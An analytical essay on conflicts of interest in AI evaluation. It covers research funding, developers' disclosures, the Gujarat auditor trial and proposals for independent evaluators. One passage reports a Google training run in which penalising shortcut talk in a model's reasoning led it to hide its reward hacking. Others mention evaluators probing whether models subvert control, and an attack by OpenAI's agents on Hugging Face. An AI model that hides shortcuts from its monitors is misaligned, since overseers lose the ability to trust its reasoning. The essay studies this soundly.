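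Critics can gain from this too, since a warning about mind control will attract more readers than a complaint about wrong gas bills. *Start Where the Pain Is*, from Critical Studies of Education & Technology, summarises a 2024 follow-up in which Vinsel complained that academics who denounce the harms of technology often study the latest hyped inventions, which few people use yet, and neglect technologies that are hurting people now. Vice applied the idea of criti-hype to predictions that AI will destroy humanity, suggesting that people who make them are often selling something.

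Vinsel's argument is a good reason to check a critic's assumptions, but it cannot show that they are false. Green and colleagues could object to an accurate claim if it helped to entrench AI, whereas a charge of criti-hype is correct only if the technology is weaker than the critic thinks. In 2021, an ethicist who worried about what mathematicians would do once AI could prove famous conjectures would have looked like a clear example of criti-hype, but five years later she would have looked well prepared.

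### Who pays for research on AI's dangers

Much of the money for research on catastrophic risks from AI has come from one funder, Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. It mainly distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit, and $55 million in 2019 to start a centre for security and technology at Georgetown University.

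In 2023 Politico reported that the funder was also supporting fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. The funder had given more than $15 million that year to RAND, a research organisation that helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. Critics told Politico that this network drew attention from present harms, such as biased software, to speculative disasters, and that the resulting rules might favour the leading AI companies. The organisations defended their independence.

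These facts establish a motive and show that the money influenced whose views were heard. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes how donors also helped create a community of researchers through fellowships, prizes and online forums. But no published study seems to have compared how donor-funded and other researchers rate the same AI systems. The evidence of bias is therefore weaker than for drug trials, where the Cochrane reviewers could compare thousands of results by funding source.

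Some evidence also goes against what these funding incentives would predict. METR relies on donations, and many people who support such work fear that AI is advancing too fast. Yet in July 2025 it published a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish their tasks when they could use AI. A donor hoping for alarming news would probably not have wanted that result. But one such trial does not show that risk research is free of bias.

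Defenders of philanthropic funding can also point out that the three grants above total about $100 million over several years, a tiny fraction of what the biggest technology companies planned to invest in 2026 alone. But philanthropy's influence depends on its share of the funding for risk research, where a young researcher may have only two or three possible funders and good reason not to annoy any of them.

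### Companies that warn about AI

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning research team, said in 2023 that large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction to win rules that would hurt their competitors. Such rules could well hurt smaller companies. If every developer had to spend $20 million on safety tests, a company with a $10 billion budget would spend 0.2% of it, while a start-up with $20 million would spend everything it had. Hinton replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger, which does not fit Ng's explanation.

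The companies' behaviour is also mixed. OpenAI opposed a California bill on AI safety in 2024, although its leaders had called for regulation. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules in September 2026, on the same weekend that the company published figures on how much its agents were speeding up research. Pachocki may sincerely fear the technology, but the two announcements together also gave investors reason to think it was powerful.

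Safety rules can give a company a reason to understate what its models can do. Google has set levels of dangerous capability at which it must consider further precautions, so finding that a model falls short of them can save the company time and money. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, though AI is automating some parts of it. That may be correct, but a developer's low estimate in a safety report deserves as much scrutiny as its high estimate in an advertisement.

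### How sceptical assessments have fared

In January 2025 Phan and colleagues released *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of very difficult questions from many academic fields, on which the best model scored 8%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2%. Fable could use tools, which accounts for some of the increase. The first score was also low partly because Phan and colleagues had rejected questions that leading models could already answer. Anyone who took 8% as a measure of how much AI knew at the time was therefore underestimating it.

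The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns about AI's dangers, created Humanity's Last Exam with Scale AI, which sells training data to developers. The makers could have benefited from a frightening or a flattering result. Their paper did not treat the low scores as a sign of lasting weakness, and said that models might plausibly score above 50% by the end of 2025.

People with no obvious stake have made bigger mistakes. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament that rewarded accurate predictions. Participants estimated the chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record in such tournaments, put it at 2.3%, and AI experts put it at 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The experts, who were more likely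 to have careers in AI, were slightly less wrong. Both groups underestimated AI despite being rewarded for accuracy, so an incentive to understate its abilities is not needed to explain such mistakes.

Sceptics have been more accurate when criticising AI's consistency than when predicting its limits. In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, one of AI's best-known critics, published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. The prediction in the title has held up poorly. But Marcus also complained that language models were untrustworthy, and four years later the Princeton group found that their reliability had improved much less than their accuracy.

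### What a proof checker settles

Mathematicians now have as much reason as any profession to find fault with AI. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 unsolved problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l’IA d’OpenAI* (2026) reports that by 21 October the Association for Human Mathematics had 1,008 members, 654 of whom did not use AI in their research. The members openly want to protect academic careers as well as mathematics as a rewarding human activity, according to *Plus de mille mathématiciens s'engagent à ne pas utiliser l'IA*.

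People's interests have little influence over whether a proof is judged correct if a computer can check it. To use the proof checker Lean, someone writes the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language. A small core program then accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. Lean rejects a proof with a gap even if a company wants the theorem to be true, and a rival who wants it to be false can run the same check on a laptop. By contrast, when doctors rated MYCIN's prescriptions, two of them could be expected to disagree four times in ten.

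*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) points out that people still have to confirm that the formal theorem matches the original problem. Someone could prove an easier statement and give it a famous problem's name. But the statement is usually far shorter than the proof, so experts on either side can read it themselves.

Leech and colleagues count complete Lean proofs for about 156 (42%) of the 372 results. The others depend on human readers, who make mistakes. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one had a sign error and the other two relied on it. Lean would have rejected a proof with such an error. OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts the same day.

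AHM's *Statements* (2026) calls the release "a demonstration of power", says that mathematicians did not ask for it, and denies that it advances the subject. It does not identify an error in any of the proofs. Howlett, in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, reports an earlier declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, who saw a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and mathematics. Fear for their own jobs poorly explains their position, because few mathematicians have safer jobs. Other mathematicians praised results that threaten their profession. One said that if a human had done the same, "it would be an instant Fields Medal", according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026).

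In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of taking up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denied having seen that work. Both sides have prestige at stake. Lean, the software that checked the proof, cannot settle who deserves the credit, because that depends on who knew what and when.

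### When nobody can check the answer

A correct proof shows that an AI system succeeded once, but it is weak evidence of how often the system succeeds. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems. The model produced results on 372 of them (9%) and fully solved 63% of those, or about 6% of the total. That is a remarkable achievement, since experts had failed to solve any of these problems. But the model would probably fail on another problem of the same kind.

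A low success rate is tolerable when a program can check the answers. If only five of a system's 100 attempts at a proof are correct, the checker will find them. But if a company asks the same system 100 times whether to buy a competitor, and only five of the answers are good, no program can pick those out, and the company may not know for years whether it chose well. Developers can also use automatic checks to train a model on millions of problems, which they can't do with advice that takes years to evaluate.

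The available evidence fits this explanation. TechRadar reports that three Microsoft researchers tested models on long delegated tasks in 52 fields, including accounting and science, and concluded that Python programming was the only field for which most models were ready. A programmer can run Python code and see whether it works. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* covers eight cases, described by OpenAI and academic partners, in which agents updated and sped up old research software, but much of the scientists' effort went into verifying the results. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls models "jagged" when they match experts on many hard tasks but fail at some that most people find simple.

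### When developers publish bad news

OpenAI published some unflattering figures in *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on its own researchers' use of AI agents, which suggests that developers do not only want to look good. In October the agents finished without help an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the tasks that involved writing code to run finished models. OpenAI's researchers also complained about the agents' poor judgement and "AI slop".

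Along with the failures, investors could see that the agents had improved since March, when they finished only 23% of the shorter tasks and 13% of the longer ones. Admitting the failures also makes the successes easier to believe. Some of the improvement may have come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate, since the mix of tasks changed.

OpenAI's earlier report, in September, was less open. The company announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", and Gear Live (2026) complained that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, measured it and published the result. Jungco (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed human help. The Rundown AI notes that the success charts also left out uncertain outcomes. For example, if agents succeed at 40 tasks, fail at 40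 and have uncertain outcomes on 20, the success rate is 50% when the uncertain tasks are excluded and 40% when they are counted as failures.

Google published a more awkward result in October 2026. Its models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text to catch a model taking shortcuts, such as exploiting a flaw in a test instead of solving the problem. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning as well. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common, while signs of shortcuts in the answers rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run. In a similar run without the penalty on reasoning, the mentions stayed roughly constant. An assessor who judged the model by its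 written reasoning would have thought it was improving.

This result weakens a kind of evidence that Google uses to argue that its models are safe, so we would not expect Google to publish it out of simple self-interest. But the run was small and was not part of any product, so the admission did Google little harm. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) also uses the episode to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning, which presents the company as careful.

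Anyone looking for a selfish motive can find one for candour as easily as for boasting, so finding one doesn't explain either. Following the same measure for several years would be more informative. OpenAI published its agents' failures while their success rate was rising. If the success rate falls and OpenAI publishes the new figures just as prominently, the wish to impress investors will be a much less convincing explanation for its candour.

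## Which rules for paying and checking evaluators make their reports more accurate?

Almost anyone who assesses AI has some motive to bias the result, so it matters which rules lead them to report what they actually find. The best experimental evidence comes from research on factory pollution in India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year. Plants normally chose and paid their auditors, so an auditor who reported high pollution could expect to lose the customer. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment with 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 plants under the usual system and changed several rules at once for the other 233.

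For those 233 plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random. A central pool paid each auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements. Engineers revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their figures were close to the engineers'.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but 59% actually did. Many of the false figures were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the worst polluters. A cut of that size is enough to make an average plant cleaner than about 58% of plants under the old system.

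Some auditors worked under both systems in the same period and reported more truthfully where the new rules applied. They evidently knew how to measure pollution, so better training would not have solved the problem.

The trial can't show which rule mattered most, because all 233 plants got the whole package. Suppose a false report earns an auditor a gain *G*, such as next year's contract, and a re-check exposes it with probability *p*, in which case the auditor loses *L*. An auditor who cares only about money will be honest if *pL* is greater than *G*. If the contract is worth $1,000 and engineers re-check one report in five, the penalty has to exceed $5,000. Random assignment reduces *G*, because the plant can't rehire a friendly auditor, while re-checks raise *p* and the accuracy bonus raises *L*. Any one of these changes might have been enough, or they might have worked only in combination.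 The higher fee may have helped too, since an auditor who earns less than the cost of taking samples is tempted to invent the numbers. Comparing the two years doesn't isolate the effect of the bonus either, because by the second year auditors had also learned that engineers would in fact re-check reports.

Gujarat's regulator could use the results without separating these effects, and in 2015 it adopted random assignment of auditors. But an AI company that copies only one of the rules, such as paying through a central pool, can't assume it will get the same improvement.

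### Registering the test in advance

An assessor can also mislead people with accurate numbers, by choosing which outcome to emphasise after seeing the data. Medical researchers try to prevent this by registering a trial, which means publicly recording its main outcome in advance. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, about when registration began, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published later.

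Registration may not explain the whole drop, because newer treatments had to improve on medical care that was already better. But 12 of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If the researchers had been free to present that as the main result, about half of the later trials would have looked successful, which is close to the old rate.

An AI evaluator could similarly register the tests, the instructions to the model, the number of attempts and the scoring rule. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends such a plan. Evaluators would explain any later changes and report exploratory tests separately from planned ones, so they could still investigate unexpected faults.

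Having to register test plans in advance would restrain AI developers less than it restrains drug companies, because a developer can test a model overnight and then register only the benchmarks on which the model did well. A drug company can't secretly run a five-year heart trial before registering it. The rule should work better for an outside evaluator who gets access to the model only after filing the plan.

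### When disclosure backfires

Disclosing a conflict of interest is easier than removing it, but can make advice worse. In an experiment reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), volunteers guessed the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each got a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar closely. The guessers earned money for accuracy, but some advisers earned more if the guess was high. Those advisers suggested about $20 on average when guessers did not know about this incentive, and about $24 when they did. Guessers who knew discounted the advice, but by too little, and they earned less than those who did not know. The advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected the discount, or because the disclosure made them feel entitled to exaggerate.

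Readers can also discount a report too heavily because of who funded it. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) gave 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The doctors were less willing to prescribe a drug if industry had funded its trial, and the effect was as large for rigorous trials as for weak ones. Some distrust was reasonable given the evidence of sponsorship bias, but a doctor who distrusts a rigorous trial as much as a weak one may miss a good drug.

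Neither result is a reason to keep conflicts secret. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) found that advisers who could avoid a conflict did so more often if they had to disclose it. An AI evaluator can turn down shares or a fee, but not access to the company's systems, which it needs to do the job.

### Who pays AI evaluators now

METR has never accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of their models' output for free. Most of its funding comes from donations, which it refuses from employees of the leading AI companies. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office. In the six months to August 2026 it raised commitments of about $71 million, according to METR's *Updates*, so it does not currently need money from developers.

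Anthropic also pays an evaluator, the consulting company Accenture. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic said when it announced the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic chooses and pays its evaluator, as plants did under Gujarat's old system. Accenture also helps its own clients install Anthropic's models, so it has a second reason to want them to look dependable. American law bars accountants from selling many other services to companies they audit, and Kalkar and colleagues want a similar rule for AI evaluators.

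### What Anthropic and OpenAI allow

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun work. A Ukrainian news report (Sizov, 2026) quotes the terms on access and redaction. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms differ, and the table gives those of Transluce and Apollo as examples.

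| | Anthropic's terms for METR | OpenAI's terms for its assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | Anthropic | OpenAI, which must also approve Transluce's individual staff |
| What can the evaluator see? | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff can see, using company laptops and internal tools | Selected models and records; OpenAI decides on Transluce's requests for more |
| What may the company remove or delay? | Information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | It may ask for redactions of confidential information and for delays |
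| What may the evaluator publish? | Its own assessments, and its opinion of any redactions | Its own reports, but Transluce may publish no results on models used only inside OpenAI |

Anthropic's terms formally give the evaluator more freedom. Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners. Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily and could presumably withdraw it.

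How the narrow categories are applied also needs checking. METR's assessment of AI's effect on Anthropic's research came out three weeks after the October announcement, but Anthropic had a broader right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the key evidence. The two sides may have agreed those terms before the announcement. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and wrote that much of what Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations. Even if METR is honest, readers who can't see that evidence have to trust its judgement.

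Earlier terms were even stricter. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) used only Anthropic's report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but a veto can make evaluators cautious even if it is never used.

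Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's limits. OpenAI pays Transluce nothing but covers its computing during the six-week project. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full, unredacted findings. Transluce cannot publish results about internal models, which is a serious gap because a company's own staff may rely on such a model for months before customers see it.

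Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI can't demand that Apollo redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The confirmation requirement protects OpenAI from careless remarks by its staff, but it also gives the company influence over evidence that may be hard to get any other way.

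Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's promise, though he welcomes the assessments because nobody forced the company to allow them. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert human control. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reports that by early December Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the project and that this might prevent a definite finding. An inconclusive report could mislead a customer without being false, because the customer could easily mistake "we found no evidence" for good news.

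Goodfire's role is closer to a supplier's. It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An evaluator's owners might be lenient toward a company that might buy them, as American patent examiners were toward firms that might hire them. Goodfire's refusal is some evidence that its owners would not do this, but OpenAI or another developer could make a higher offer.

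### Paying without choosing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular audits of the leading developers, covering their safety practices as well as their models. Auditors would disclose their financial ties. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and staff would have to wait before moving between companies and auditors. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Auditors would state how much confidence each audit justified, on a four-level scale, and the findings would lapse once the system had changed too much. The researchers place today's best practice at the lowest level. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and nobody yet knows how to conduct such an audit.

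Brundage and colleagues call for urgently exploring ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues offer a detailed plan. They compare the present market to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could take its securities to another. Under their plan, the law would make AI companies pay into a common fund. The fund's administrator would choose an evaluator from the approved organisations that bid, considering skill before price. A company could object that an evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, but could not pick a different one.

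The administrator would pay evaluators for completing agreed stages of the work, whatever they found. Evaluators would earn nothing extra for finding more faults, since that would replace an incentive to be lenient with one to be harsh. The fund would reserve money for repeating tests, and an oversight body would review a random sample of evaluations. If a company withheld necessary information, the evaluator could report that the evidence was insufficient, so a company could not pass by keeping information secret.

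This plan has most of the elements of the Gujarat trial, but not the bonus for accuracy. That bonus would work for an evaluator who estimates how often a program misses tumours, because a larger test could check the estimate. It would be hard to apply to a judgement about whether a model might someday deceive its developer, because it may be years before anyone can check it.

Kalkar and colleagues also want evaluators to test products where people use them. An audit of whether a model could help build a weapon does little to help a hospital buy a diagnostic program based on that model. Yet of the eight American laws and bills they list, the three that provide for regular audits of leading models or their developers all concern catastrophic risks. From 2028, Illinois will require annual audits of large developers by auditors who are financially independent of them. California will certify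 evaluators but does not require anyone to use them. Connecticut is starting a voluntary trial with up to five evaluators and state standards that may cover other harms.

Many contributors to these two proposals work in AI evaluation, including staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce who worked on *Frontier AI Auditing*. They know the practical obstacles well, but compulsory audits would also bring their field more work.

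### Can outsiders do the job?

An independent evaluator who understands too little may be less accurate than a biased insider. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught problems such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, because these problems arose much earlier in development. On this view, evaluators need to work inside the company developing the model, where they can examine its monitoring and its unreleased models.

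Evaluators may become friends with the people whose work they check, and in AI many already are. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to the company, it has too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

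Gyges is right about METR's lack of authority, but the social ties have not kept METR from criticising Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) wrote that the company's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. In an updated review, METR anticipated changes to Anthropic's report. One such review is not enough to show that METR is always so frank, but auditors in Gujarat seldom reported bad news at all under the old rules.

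Stricter rules on independence would also make evaluators scarcer. Kalkar and colleagues note that the pool of qualified people is small and overlaps heavily with the companies' staff, so a long waiting period could exclude many people who know how the systems work. They suggest testing evaluators' skill, sometimes with simulated cases that they cannot tell from real work. This would help most if the tests included systems with known faults, because a lenient evaluator and an incompetent one would both fail to report them.

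### Can a fund or a donor be neutral?

Companies could try to influence whoever runs a common fund, so Kalkar and colleagues would keep both companies and evaluators out of its management and have a public body approve its budget. They cite the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States and collects its fees from those companies. The board is a good precedent for funding inspectors but not for assigning auditors, because listed companies still choose and pay their own.

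Re-checks can fail if the firm being checked learns in advance what will be inspected, as happened with the board. Employees of the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, with help from current board staff and former staff who had recently joined KPMG. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges that included using this information to alter past audit work. An AI developer that learned in advance which test its model would face could prepare in a similar way, so the fund would have to keep re-checks secret as well as random.

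American drug regulation, another of their models, has a different weakness. Drug companies' fees fund much of the government's review of new medicines, and the regulator negotiates the programme's goals with the industry every five years. The companies can't choose a lenient reviewer, but they can press for faster reviews of every drug.

Evaluators funded by donations can avoid taking fees from developers, but donors have interests too. METR's supporters include Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded, and METR has also received grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, which mainly distributes Dustin Moskovitz's fortune. Schmidt, Tallinn and Moskovitz all invested in Anthropic in 2021. They may since have sold or given away their shares, and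 people who give to AI safety work often fear AI, so they could have reasons to want either good or bad news about the company. No public evidence shows that any of the three influenced a finding.

An evaluator with many donors can annoy one of them without risking most of its funding. Relying on a single sponsor can be awkward, as Epoch found when OpenAI funded its FrontierMath benchmark. But donors can stop giving at any time, so a fund that the law requires companies to pay into would be steadier.

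### Testing the rules on AI

No published experiment seems to have tested these rules on AI evaluators. There are too few leading developers for a trial like Gujarat's, but companies sell hundreds of AI products to hospitals. A regulator could take 400 of these products, let the sellers of 200 choose their own evaluators, and assign evaluators to the other 200 at random. In each group, it could tell 100 randomly chosen evaluators that someone would repeat part of their work. Every evaluator would get the same fee from a common fund and estimate how often the product made mistakes. The regulator would then measure the true rate on a large set of new cases. Unlike the Gujarat trial, this would show how much random assignment and re-checks each improved accuracy, and whether they worked better together.
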